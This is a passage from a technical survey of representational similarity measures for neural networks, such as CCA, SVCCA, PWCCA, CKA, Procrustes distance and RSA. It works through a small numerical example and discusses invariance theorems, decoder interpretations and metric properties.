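*M* = (*XᵀX*)^(−1/2) · *XᵀY* · (*YᵀY*)^(−1/2).

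The middle factor of *M* contains, for each pair of neurons from *X* and *Y*, the sum over inputs of the products of their activations. The outer factors whiten the two layers by rescaling and mixing the neurons so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The canonical correlations are the singular values of *M*. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection), and the singular values are the amounts of stretch.

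In the example, *XᵀX*, *ZᵀZ* and *XᵀZ* are diagonal matrices with diagonal entries (16, 4), (4, 16) and (8, 8). The first diagonal entry of *M* is therefore 8/(√16 · √4) = 1, and the second is 8/(√4 · √16) = 1. Both canonical correlations are 1, and so is their mean. The correlations are perfect because each neuron of *Z* is a multiple of the matching neuron of *X*.

### SVCCA

SVCCA first reduces each centered matrix to its leading principal components, using the singular value decomposition. If *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on are the singular values of *X* from largest to smallest, component *i* accounts for the share *σ*ᵢ² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …) of the variance. The researcher keeps the fewest components whose shares add up to at least a chosen threshold, which Raghu and colleagues generally set at 99%. CCA then compares the two reduced matrices, and the SVCCA score is the sum of the canonical correlations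 divided by the number of components in the smaller matrix.

Raghu and colleagues needed CCA because two layers have no natural alignment, but CCA alone does not show how many directions matter in a layer. Its whitening step gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the one with the most variance. Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. When they kept only the 25 highest-ranked SVCCA directions in one 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, the network was nearly as accurate as before. If two 512-neuron layers matched perfectly in 25 directions and not at all in the other 487, their mean CCA score would be only 25/512, or about 0.05.

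The appendix of the SVCCA paper gives an example with three layers. Layer A has 50 directions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B and carry other useful information in C. CCA produces the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. Truncation leaves about 50 directions in B and 200 in C, so the two cases differ in the number of directions kept. The mean score is still 1 in both cases, because the formula divides by the size of the smaller layer, A. A reader who sees only the SVCCA score would therefore miss the useful information that C has and A lacks.

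Truncation also helps numerically. Kornblith and colleagues point out that CCA is sensitive to small disturbances when a layer's largest and smallest variances are very different. Whitening divides by the square root of each variance, which magnifies any error in the tiny ones.

In the example, the singular values of *X* are 4 and 2. Their squares are 16 and 4, so the first component carries 80% of the variance and the second 20%. *Z* has the same singular values, but its first component is the second neuron. A 99% threshold keeps both components of each matrix, and SVCCA gives 1, as CCA does. A 75% threshold keeps only the first component of each, which is the pattern (2, 2, −2, −2) for *X*, separating left from right, and (2, −2, 2, −2) for *Z*, separating top from bottom. The products of their matching entries are 4, −4, −4 and 4, which add up to 0, so the correlation and the SVCCA score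 are both 0.

The main text of the *SVCCA* paper sets the threshold at 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. With the appendix formula, the first component of *X* accounts for 4/6, or 67%, of the total, so a 75% threshold would keep both components and the score would be 1.

### PWCCA

Projection-weighted CCA replaces the hard cutoff with a weighted average. Morcos and colleagues objected that an unweighted mean treats every canonical direction as equally important to the layer.

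Let *h*ᵢ be the weighted sum *Xw* that belongs to the *i*-th canonical correlation, rescaled to length 1, and let *x*ⱼ be the *j*-th column of *X*. The weight and the score are

*α*ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|, and PWCCA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*ρ*ᵢ / Σᵢ *α*ᵢ.

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. A direction gets a large weight if many neurons, or a few very active ones, vary along it. Small numerical errors can leave the *h*ᵢ not quite perpendicular, so Morcos and colleagues orthogonalize them first. They also combined the weighting with a variance cut in some experiments.

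For *X* and *Z*, *h*₁ is (½, ½, −½, −½) and *h*₂ is (½, −½, ½, −½). The dot products of *h*₁ with the first and second columns of *X* are 4 and 0, so *α*₁ = 4. For *h*₂ they are 0 and 2, so *α*₂ = 2. The score is (4 · 1 + 2 · 1)/6 = 1. When all the canonical correlations are 1, their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are.

The weights do matter if the last two rows of *Z* are exchanged, which swaps the second network's responses to c and d. Its first neuron is still a multiple of the first neuron of *X*, but its second neuron is uncorrelated with both neurons of *X*, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 and their mean is 0.5. PWCCA is 4/6, or 0.67, with weights from *X*, where the shared direction is the strong one, and 2/6, or 0.33, with weights from the altered *Z*, where it is the weak one. The score therefore depends on the order of the two networks, so Kornblith and colleagues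 added the scores from both orders in their comparisons.

### Linear CKA

Like RSA, CKA compares relations between inputs, but it uses dot products where RSA usually uses distances. The first step is to compute the Gram matrices *K* = *XXᵀ* and *L* = *YYᵀ*. The entry of *K* for inputs *i* and *j* is the dot product of rows *i* and *j* of *X*, which is large when the two activity patterns are strong and point the same way. In the example, the table gives the entry of *K* followed by the entry of *L*.

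| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 5 | 3, −3 | −3, 3 | −5, −5 |
| **b** | 3, −3 | 5, 5 | −5, −5 | −3, 3 |
| **c** | −3, 3 | −5, −5 | 5, 5 | 3, −3 |
| **d** | −5, −5 | −3, 3 | 3, −3 | 5, 5 |

The next step is to center *K* by multiplying it on both sides by the centering matrix *H*, which has 1 − 1/*n* on its diagonal and −1/*n* everywhere else. This makes every row and column add up to zero. For dot products, it has the same effect as centering the neurons at the start. The rows in the table already add up to zero, so this step changes nothing here.

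The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then measures how far the two centered tables agree:

HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)².

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For these symmetric tables, the trace of their product equals the sum of the products of matching entries. The four diagonal entries contribute 25 each, or 100 in total. Among the pairs of different inputs, a with d and b with c contribute 25 each, and the other four contribute −9 each, for a total of 14. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the trace is 100 + 28 = 128, and HSIC is 128/9, or about 14.2.

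HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the values that each table gets with itself:

CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √( HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*) ).

Multiplying *K* by itself gives a trace of 100 + 2 · (50 + 36) = 272, and so does multiplying *L* by itself. The factors of 9 cancel, so linear CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this ratio as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. With dot products, the score ranges from 0 to 1, so unlike an RSA score, it is never negative.

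A second route to the same number avoids the *n* by *n* tables. Kornblith and colleagues show that for centered matrices

CKA = ‖*YᵀX*‖² / ( ‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. In the example *ZᵀX* has entries 8, 0, 0 and 8, whose squares add up to 128. The entries of *XᵀX* are 16, 0, 0 and 4, with squares adding up to 272, and those of *ZᵀZ* give the same total. This form needs tables only as large as the numbers of neurons. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons per layer, it handles 262,144 entries at a time where a Gram matrix has 100 million.

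The second route also shows why CKA is lower than CCA here. CCA divides each neuron by its own spread before comparing, which removes the whole difference between *X* and *Z*. CKA divides each matrix only by its overall size, so the result still reflects that the strong direction in one network is the weak direction in the other.

### Other kernels

CKA also works when another similarity function, or kernel, replaces the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

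*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = exp( −*d*ᵢⱼ² / (2*σ*²) ).

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the Euclidean distance between the two rows and *σ* is the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical activity patterns and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, faster if the bandwidth is small. Kornblith and colleagues set *σ* to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that doubling every activation leaves the score unchanged. The two kernels gave them similar results in most experiments, and they used the linear one by default.

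The median distance in the example is 4 for both networks. When *σ* is 0.8 times the median, RBF CKA is 0.49, close to the linear score. It rises to 0.73 at 0.4 times the median and to above 0.99 at 0.2 times. When the bandwidth is this narrow, each input is similar to almost nothing but itself in both networks, so the two tables look alike however the inputs are arranged. Using only four inputs exaggerates the effect, but a score from a narrow kernel still needs to be reported with its bandwidth.

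Both versions use the plain formula for HSIC, which overstates similarity when there are few inputs. Klabunde and colleagues stress that it is important to use a debiased estimate, especially when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes method takes the idea of rotating one representation onto the other literally. It looks for the orthogonal matrix *Q* that brings *XQ* as close as possible to *Y*, and reports the mismatch that remains:

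*d*²(*X*, *Y*) = min over *Q* of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*XᵀY*‖∗.

The symbol ‖ ‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The best *Q* is the product of the two rotations in the singular value decomposition of *XᵀY*, without the stretch between them. The measure is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match.

In the example, the squared entries of *X* add up to 20, as do those of *Z*. The singular values of *XᵀZ* are 8 and 8, so the squared distance is 20 + 20 − 2 · 16 = 8. The best rotation is no rotation. A quarter turn would lay one rectangle exactly over the other, but it would put all four inputs on the wrong corners and raise the squared mismatch from 8 to 40.

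Papers report this quantity in several forms. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, divide each centered matrix by its Frobenius norm before computing the squared distance, which then lies between 0 and 2. For *X* and *Z* it is 2 − 2 · 16/20 = 0.4. Other researchers give the share of one matrix's variance that the other reproduces after rotation, here 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics* also allows a scaling factor, which raises the share to 0.64. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prefer the unsquared distance, or an angle derived from the same rotation, because both obey the triangle inequality. Two networks that are both close to a third therefore cannot be far from each other, which matters when sorting many networks into clusters.

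Rotating one space onto another requires both to have the same number of dimensions. If the layers differ in width, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower one, which loses no information, or reduce the wider one to its leading principal components. Reducing it requires choosing how many components to keep, and Khaous and Wisniewski point out that the definition of the measure does not specify that number.

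### A rotated copy of *X*

The rotation by about 37 degrees from the cat and dog example turns a point (*x*, *y*) into (0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*). Applied to *X*, it gives a matrix *R* with rows (1, 2), (2.2, 0.4), (−2.2, −0.4) and (−1, −2). No entry of *R* equals the corresponding entry of *X*. But *R* = *XQ* for an orthogonal *Q*, so

*RRᵀ* = *XQQᵀXᵀ* = *XXᵀ*.

The Gram matrix of *R* is identical to that of *X*, and linear CKA is 272/272 = 1.

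The Euclidean distances must match too, since the Gram matrix determines them. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the identity *d*ᵢⱼ² = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ. For inputs a and b, the squared distance is 5 + 5 − 2 · 3 = 4, so the distance is 2. Calculating the distance directly in *R*, from (1, 2) to (2.2, 0.4), also gives √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. RSA with Euclidean distances therefore correlates two identical lists and gives 1. RBF CKA also gives 1, because its kernel depends only on these distances.

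The CCA family gives 1 because every weighted sum of the neurons in *X* is also a weighted sum of the neurons in *R*. SVCCA gives 1 at either threshold because the principal components rotate with the points.

| Measure | *X* and *Z* | *X* and *R* |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.5 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | −0.16 | 1 |
| RSA, correlation distance | −0.5 | −0.5 |
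| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, both components kept | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 75% of variance | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 1 |
| Procrustes, squared and normalized (0 is a perfect match) | 0.4 | 0 |

Unlike the other measures, RSA in its original form, which uses correlation distance, does not treat a rotated copy as the same representation. The correlation between two activity patterns depends on which neurons are above each pattern's own average, and rotation can change that. In *X*, the first neuron is more active than the second for both a and b, and their correlation distance is 0. In *R*, the first neuron is less active than the second for a but still more active for b, so the distance rises to 2.

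### Turning layers into matrices

For a convolutional layer, the researcher first has to turn each image's grid of activations into rows and columns. They can make every grid position a separate row, unroll the grid into one long row, or average each channel (the activations of one scanning neuron) over the grid. The table gives the sizes of the three resulting matrices for 10,000 images and a layer of 64 channels, each with an 8 by 8 grid.

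| Treatment | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Each grid position is a separate row | 640,000 | 64 |
| Each image is one long row | 10,000 | 4,096 |
| Each channel is averaged over the grid | 10,000 | 64 |

Putting all of an image's activations in one long row allows comparisons between layers with different grids, but it discards the layout of the image. Williams and colleagues showed this with pictures whose pixels were all shuffled in the same way. A measure computed on long rows gives the same value for the shuffled pictures as for the originals, since shuffling pixels only reorders columns. Giving each position its own row keeps the layout, and Williams and colleagues used this arrangement for a version of their distance that tolerates shifts of the image but not shuffling. Both grids must then have the same height and width, so the researcher may have to enlarge the smaller one. Morcos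 and colleagues averaged over the grid, which gives a small matrix but removes all information about where in the image a feature occurred.

CCA correlates two matrices row by row, so the result depends on which rows are matched. Exchanging two rows of *Z* lowered the mean canonical correlation from 1 to 0.5. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) therefore gives a mistaken reason for also treating positions as rows when layers are at different depths, namely that CCA assumes no correspondence between data points. The practice may still be defensible when a given position covers roughly the same part of the image in both layers, but the researcher has to check that it does.

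Long rows also add a lot of computation for the CCA family. With 4,096 columns, each table of products between neurons has nearly 17 million entries. Raghu and colleagues reduce the work by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its grid as a sum of waves. Waves of different frequencies are then uncorrelated, so the table reduces to 64 separate blocks of 64 by 64, with about 262,000 entries in total. The result is exact if the images include all their shifted versions and the network treats opposite edges of an image as joined.

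For language models, each row often represents a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. They recorded activations at four points within each sublayer, before and after operations such as rescaling. The results depended on the point, so a layer number alone does not fully describe what a researcher compared.

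### Choosing the inputs

A researcher also has to decide how many inputs to use and where to get them. More inputs make the estimates steadier, especially for CCA, but RSA needs a distance for every pair of inputs, and 10,000 inputs form 49,995,000 pairs. Kornblith and colleagues mostly computed CKA on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they compared CKA with CCA across architectures, they used the larger training set to avoid putting the CCA methods at a disadvantage.

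The choice of inputs can affect the scores as much as the number of inputs. Suppose the four-input example gains a fifth input, e, that both networks place at (10, 10), far from the others, while their representations of the first four stay the same. After centering again, linear CKA between *X* and *Z* rises from 0.47 to 0.97, because most of the variance in both networks now comes from the distance between e and the other inputs. RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.89. Mean CCA falls from 1 to 0.90, below CKA, because no single linear transformation now turns *X* into *Z*.

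In neuroscience, and in some studies of language and speech, each row is the average of many inputs with the same label, so the researcher must also choose the labels. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect of this choice for vowels, where an independent standard exists. The main resonances of the vocal tract place the vowels of a language on a two-dimensional map, which researchers can obtain from a recording without a neural network. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech with such maps in fifteen languages, and asked how much more closely trained speech models match the map than simple spectral features do.

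The difference of interest was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, shifted it by 0.146 on average. Changing which stretches of audio counted as examples of a vowel shifted it from −0.047 to −0.002 in one language. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 shifted it by only 0.005.

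## What the mathematics shows about each measure

In the worked example, CCA gave *X* and *Z* a score of 1 and linear CKA gave them 0.47. Several mathematical results explain such differences. They hold for any pair of activation matrices, so checking them doesn't require training a network.

### A limit on measures that ignore stretching

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure cannot distinguish between wide layers if it is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. Let *X* and *Y* be any two *n* × *p* matrices of rank *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *p* is the number of neurons. Rank *n* means that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a measure *s* satisfies *s*(*X*, *T*) = *s*(*XA*, *T*) for every invertible matrix *A* and any other representation *T*, then *s*(*X*, *T*) = *s*(*Y*,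 *T*).

The proof takes five steps.

1. Add *p* − *n* rows to *X* that are independent of one another and perpendicular to all the existing rows. The result, *X*′, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it has an inverse.
2. Extend *Y* to a square matrix *Y*′ in the same way.
3. Let *A* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible too.
4. By construction *X*′*A* = *Y*′, and the top *n* rows of this equation are *XA* = *Y*.
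5. Therefore *s*(*X*, *T*) = *s*(*XA*, *T*) = *s*(*Y*, *T*).

Choosing *T* = *X* gives *s*(*Y*, *X*) = *s*(*X*, *X*), so any two such layers match perfectly. For example, take photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck, and two layers of three neurons each. One layer places the cat near the dog, and the other places it near the truck. If both layers' matrices have rank three, an invertible linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, so the two layers get a perfect score.

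Centering a layer's activation matrix makes its rows add up to zero, so its rank is at most *n* − 1 for *n* inputs. CCA therefore gives 1 for any two centered layers of rank *n* − 1, which a layer can reach with *n* − 1 neurons instead of the *n* needed without centering. With four inputs, for example, CCA gives 1 for any two centered layers of rank three.

A convolutional layer with 64 channels and a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 activations per image, more than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. If each image is one row of the activation matrix, CCA cannot distinguish two such layers of full rank, even with the whole training set. Kornblith and colleagues consider it unnatural for a measure to need more examples than the network needed for training.

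Treating each grid position as a row avoids the problem because the matrix then has far more rows than columns. SVCCA can also avoid it by discarding components, but it then loses part of its invariance, because stretching the representation can change which components pass the threshold. The theorem requires invariance in only one of the two arguments, so it also applies to linear regression from one layer to another. A layer with as many independent neurons as there are inputs can predict any other layer perfectly on those inputs.

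### The dispute over the right invariance

The theorem limits where a measure that ignores stretches is usable, but it does not show that ignoring them is wrong when there are many inputs. Raghu and colleagues argue for ignoring stretches because the next layer can undo them by adjusting its weights. The network's output then stays the same, so on this view the similarity score should too.

Kornblith and colleagues agree that the next layer can do this, but argue that training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In the linear case, it learns fastest along the directions with the most variance.

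The matrices *X* and *Z* illustrate this. Suppose a single linear neuron takes one of them as input, starts with zero weights and learns to reproduce a target value for each input. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient descent step multiplies the error along a principal component by 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the step size and *λ* is the component's squared singular value. With *η* = 1/32, the factors are 0.5 for the large component (*λ* = 16) and 0.875 for the small one (*λ* = 4). After five steps, 3% of the error remains along the large component and 51% along the small one. A neuron trained on *X* has therefore almost learned to separate left from right when it is about halfway to separating top from bottom. For a neuron trained on *Z*, the two directions are swapped.

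Kornblith and colleagues note that if the distribution of initial weights favours no direction, training on rotated activations produces the same distribution of learning trajectories as training on the originals. They also cite the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, as evidence that scale matters in practice.

Their other argument is empirical. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, and the distances between inputs depend mainly on those components. Image-generation methods such as style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, also rely on distances between activations.

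Raghu and colleagues argue from what a later layer could compute if it could have any weights, while Kornblith and colleagues argue from what a later layer is likely to learn in limited time. Training depends on scale, which is a good reason to expect large components to matter more. But this doesn't prove that they do in a finished network, where the next layer may have learned large weights for a small component.

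### Linear CKA as weighted CCA

Both positions correspond to weightings in a single formula. Let *u*ᵢ be the pattern across inputs of the *i*-th principal component of *X*, scaled to length 1, and let *λ*ᵢ be its squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance it carries. Let *v*ⱼ and *μ*ⱼ be the same quantities for *Y*. Substituting the singular value decompositions into the formulas for the two measures, Kornblith and colleagues obtain

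mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / *p*₁,

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ *μ*ⱼ²) ).

Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between every component of one layer and every component of the other. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components involved. In the example, the large component of *X* coincides with the small component of *Z*, and vice versa. Each of these two matches has a weight of 16 · 4 = 64, so they add up to 128, and CKA is 128/272, which is again 0.47.

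When two matching components have the same variance, their weight is the square of that variance, so small components count for very little. The table gives the scores for two layers that each have one component with 90% of the variance and ten with 1% each. The layers share some components exactly, and the rest are uncorrelated.

| Components shared | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
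| Only the large one | 0.09 | 0.999 |
| Only the ten small ones | 0.91 | 0.001 |

Linear CKA can therefore be close to 1 even when two representations disagree completely in ten of eleven directions. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the small components do, which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested in the language model BERT. CCA has the opposite weakness, because it gives the ten small components ten times the total weight of the large one, even if they are noise.

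Linear regression falls between CCA and linear CKA because it weights each overlap by the variance in the layer it predicts but not by the variance in the other. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a regularized form of CCA, suitably normalized, moves between CCA, linear regression and linear CKA as its penalty settings change. They advise against using it for exploratory work because the researcher would have to choose the penalties, which would make it less clear what "similarity" means.

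Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance, since it depends on how many neurons carry a signal. Suppose a network with representation *X* gains three extra copies of its second neuron. The copies add no new information, and the next layer could divide its old weight among the four identical neurons. But the variance of the top-bottom component quadruples, and linear CKA between the old and new layers is 0.86. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves in general that scaling and duplicating neurons reweights the directions in linear CKA, so two networks can meet one of the paper's exact standards of alignment and still score below 1.

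### RSA and CKA after centering

RSA and CKA come from different fields and usually give different numbers. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that most of this difference comes from centering the table. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, states the result for RDMs of squared Euclidean distances compared by cosine, as in CKA.

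The proof is short. Each squared distance is *D*ᵢⱼ = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ, where *K* is the Gram matrix. Centering a table subtracts the mean of each row and each column and adds back the overall mean. The term *K*ᵢᵢ is the same all along row *i*, so centering removes it, and it removes *K*ⱼⱼ for the same reason. What remains is

*HDH* = −2 *HKH*,

where *H* is the centering matrix. Both networks' tables have the factor −2, so it cancels in the cosine, and the score equals linear CKA.

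For *X* and *Z*, the cosine between the uncentered tables of squared distances is 1,056/1,344, or 0.79. Every row of both tables has a mean of 10, so centering subtracts 10 from every entry, including the zeros on the diagonal. This lowers the cosine to 0.47, which is the CKA score.

Ordinary Pearson correlation also subtracts a mean, but it subtracts one overall mean instead of separate row and column means, and it leaves out the diagonal. Applied to the squared distances in the example, it gives −0.04. Williams does not analyse rank correlations such as Spearman, which are hard to treat mathematically. Published RSA scores that use correlation distance or rank correlation are therefore not the same as CKA scores.

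An uncentered cosine is also hard to interpret because distances are never negative, so unrelated networks still get a positive score. Suppose one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and their cosine is 18/54, or 1/3. Linear CKA is 0 because the two sets of positions are uncorrelated. Williams gives a similar example and notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives an uncentered score below 1/3. Williams leaves open whether researchers should always center their RDMs.

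The result extends to other kernels. With the RBF kernel, CKA is equivalent to centered RSA on a distance that rises and then levels off, so all large distances count as nearly equal.

Kornblith and colleagues show that mean squared CCA equals linear CKA computed on whitened layers, apart from a constant factor when the layers differ in width. Williams's result implies that mean squared CCA is then also a form of centered RSA, with the distances measured after whitening. All three methods can thus be versions of one calculation, differing in whether the researcher whitens the neurons and centers the table.

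Williams points out that, because of the link between CKA and centered RSA, bounds on the error of CKA also apply to centered RSA, and the statistical methods neuroscientists developed for RSA can be used with CKA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses the same link to apply its results on CKA to RSA.

### Scores as agreement between decoders

So far, these results describe geometry. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect the same scores to what a simple decoder can read from a layer. A decoder here is a list of weights *w* that produces one output per input, *Xw*. A task is a list *z* of target values, one per input. The best decoder maximizes

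*zᵀXw*/*n* − ½ *wᵀGw*, with *G* = *aC* + *bI*,

where *C* = *XᵀX*/*n* is the covariance matrix of the neurons and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term rewards outputs that line up with the targets. The setting *a* penalizes large outputs, and *b* penalizes large weights.

Harvey and colleagues find the best decoder for each of two networks on the same task, take the dot product of the decoders' outputs, and average it over random tasks whose targets have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs. The normalized average is exactly linear CKA if the only penalty is on the decoders' weights. It is mean squared CCA if the only penalty is on their outputs and the layers have equal width. Mixing the two penalties leads to the GULP distance, another published measure.

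In the four-input example, suppose a decoder for each network is trained to output 1 for input a, −1 for d and 0 for b and c. With a penalty on weights, the decoder outputs for a, b, c and d are proportional to (10, 6, −6, −10) for *X* and (10, −6, 6, −10) for *Z*. The outputs match on a and d but have opposite signs on b and c, because the penalty makes each decoder rely more on its network's large component. The cosine between the two lists is 128/272, which equals the CKA score. Without the penalty, both decoders reach the targets exactly, so their outputs are identical, consistent with the CCA score of 1.

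In the dispute over invariance, ignoring stretches makes sense if large weights are not penalized, and CKA makes sense if they are. Harvey and colleagues compare this penalty to the resources a brain needs to build and maintain strong synapses.

The interpretation applies only to linear decoders, and it averages over tasks that few networks face. Because the targets are uncorrelated, two nearly identical photographs of a cat are as likely to have opposite targets as a cat and a truck. In real tasks, similar inputs usually have similar answers. An average can also hide failures. The two layers that shared only their large component have a linear CKA of 0.999, but on a task that depends on a small component of one layer, the other layer's decoder outputs nothing useful. Harvey and colleagues also derive formulas for the best and worst agreement over all tasks, which would expose such cases.

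Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divided most measures into those that fit an explicit mapping between neurons, such as CCA and Procrustes distance, and a group that includes RSA and CKA. "What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information" (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves bounds that connect the two groups by relating decoding to Procrustes distance. If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalized layers is small, their decoders must give similar outputs on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between the layers is concentrated in a few directions. For example, suppose each layer spreads its variance evenly over 100 directions, and the layers share none of them. With each layer's total variance normalized to 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 2, the largest possible, but the average squared difference between decoder outputs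 is only 0.02, mostly because each decoder's output is small.

### Why CKA is not a metric

A researcher comparing thousands of networks needs the scores to be consistent with one another. A distance is a metric if it is zero only for equivalent items, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two items is never more than the distance by way of a third. Williams and colleagues show that 1 − CKA, the obvious way to turn CKA into a distance, can violate the triangle inequality.

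For example, let *M* be a square between the two rectangles, with the four inputs at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). Linear CKA is 0.86 between *X* and *M*, 0.86 between *M* and *Z*, and 0.47 between *X* and *Z*. The corresponding distances are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.53, so the distance from *X* to *Z* is almost twice the sum of the other two.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, so taking its arccosine gives the angle itself, which obeys the triangle inequality. The angles in the example are 31°, 31° and 62°. The arccosine of mean CCA also obeys the triangle inequality when the layers have equal width. Taking the arccosine does not change which of two pairs is more similar, so it does not affect studies that only rank pairs. It matters for methods that combine distances, such as clustering and some fast nearest-neighbour searches, whose guarantees depend on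 the triangle inequality.

Williams and colleagues also give a general recipe for building metrics. The researcher chooses a set of allowed transformations, finds the one that best aligns the two representations, and measures the remaining distance. The set must include the inverse of each transformation and the result of applying any two in turn, and every transformation must preserve distances. These conditions ensure the triangle inequality. Combining the best alignment of *X* with *M* and the best alignment of *M* with *Z* gives an allowed alignment of *X* with *Z*, whose mismatch is at most the sum of the two separate mismatches. The distance between *X* and *Z* is the mismatch under their best alignment, so it is also at most that sum.

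Reorderings of neurons satisfy these conditions. Rotations and reflections do too, and allowing them when aligning two layers gives Procrustes distance. Stretches don't preserve distances, so a metric that is unaffected by them requires whitening both layers before rotating one onto the other. Partial whitening gives a range of metrics between Procrustes distance and an angular version of CCA.

Violations of the triangle inequality occur in real data. Williams and colleagues tested 1 minus a regularized canonical correlation score. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in a violation, compared with 14 for RSA with Spearman correlation. In the first layer of image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of architectures, the regularized score produced violations for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs. Violations are most likely when many of the networks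 are very similar, because the arccosine curve is steepest near a score of 1.

Using a proper metric, Williams and colleagues placed each network as a point in a Euclidean space of about 20 dimensions. For 95% of pairs, the distances in that space were within about 5% of the original distances for the brain regions and 10% for the classifiers. Researchers can then apply standard statistical methods, with each network as a single data point.

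### Choosing among many measures

The 2025 journal version of the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists 36 representational measures in six families. Four belong to the CCA family, nine align one representation with another, and nine compare tables of similarities between inputs. Four compare each input's nearest neighbours, three compare topological features such as holes in the cloud of points, and seven compute a statistic for each network separately. Seven of the 36 are metrics, one of them only with suitable settings.

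The survey also lists 31 of the 36 measures as unaffected by rotations and reflections, but only seven as unaffected by every invertible linear transformation. For two of those seven, this depends on the settings. The table orders some examples from strict to loose and adds linear HSIC and mutual information, which are not among the 36.

| Changes that the measure ignores | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reordering of neurons, but not rotation | Soft matching distance, correlation matching |
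| Rotation and reflection, but not rescaling | Procrustes distance without normalization, linear HSIC (CKA before its normalization) |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling | Linear CKA |
| Every invertible linear transformation | Mean CCA |
| Every invertible transformation, linear or not | Mutual information |

Kornblith and colleagues think the last row is too loose to be useful. In a network whose every layer is invertible, no layer loses information about the input, so mutual information would treat all the layers as equivalent, however much the representation changes between them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) nevertheless starts from such a definition, under which two representations are similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. That definition is useful for checking whether a layer has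 discarded information about the input.

How strict a measure should be depends on the question. A measure that ignores rotation will miss important differences if individual neurons have meanings, as they may after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the question is what a newly trained linear layer could extract given plenty of data, the measure can reasonably ignore stretching. If that layer has little time to learn or must keep its weights small, the measure should account for how much the representation varies in each direction.

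Klabunde and colleagues say a measure must ignore exactly those transformations under which the representations count as equivalent, and which transformations those are depends on the context. A proof can show what follows from a choice of invariance, but researchers have to make that choice based on their question. Kornblith and colleagues argue strongly for one choice, but still call measuring similarity an "ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on.

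## What comparisons of trained vision networks found

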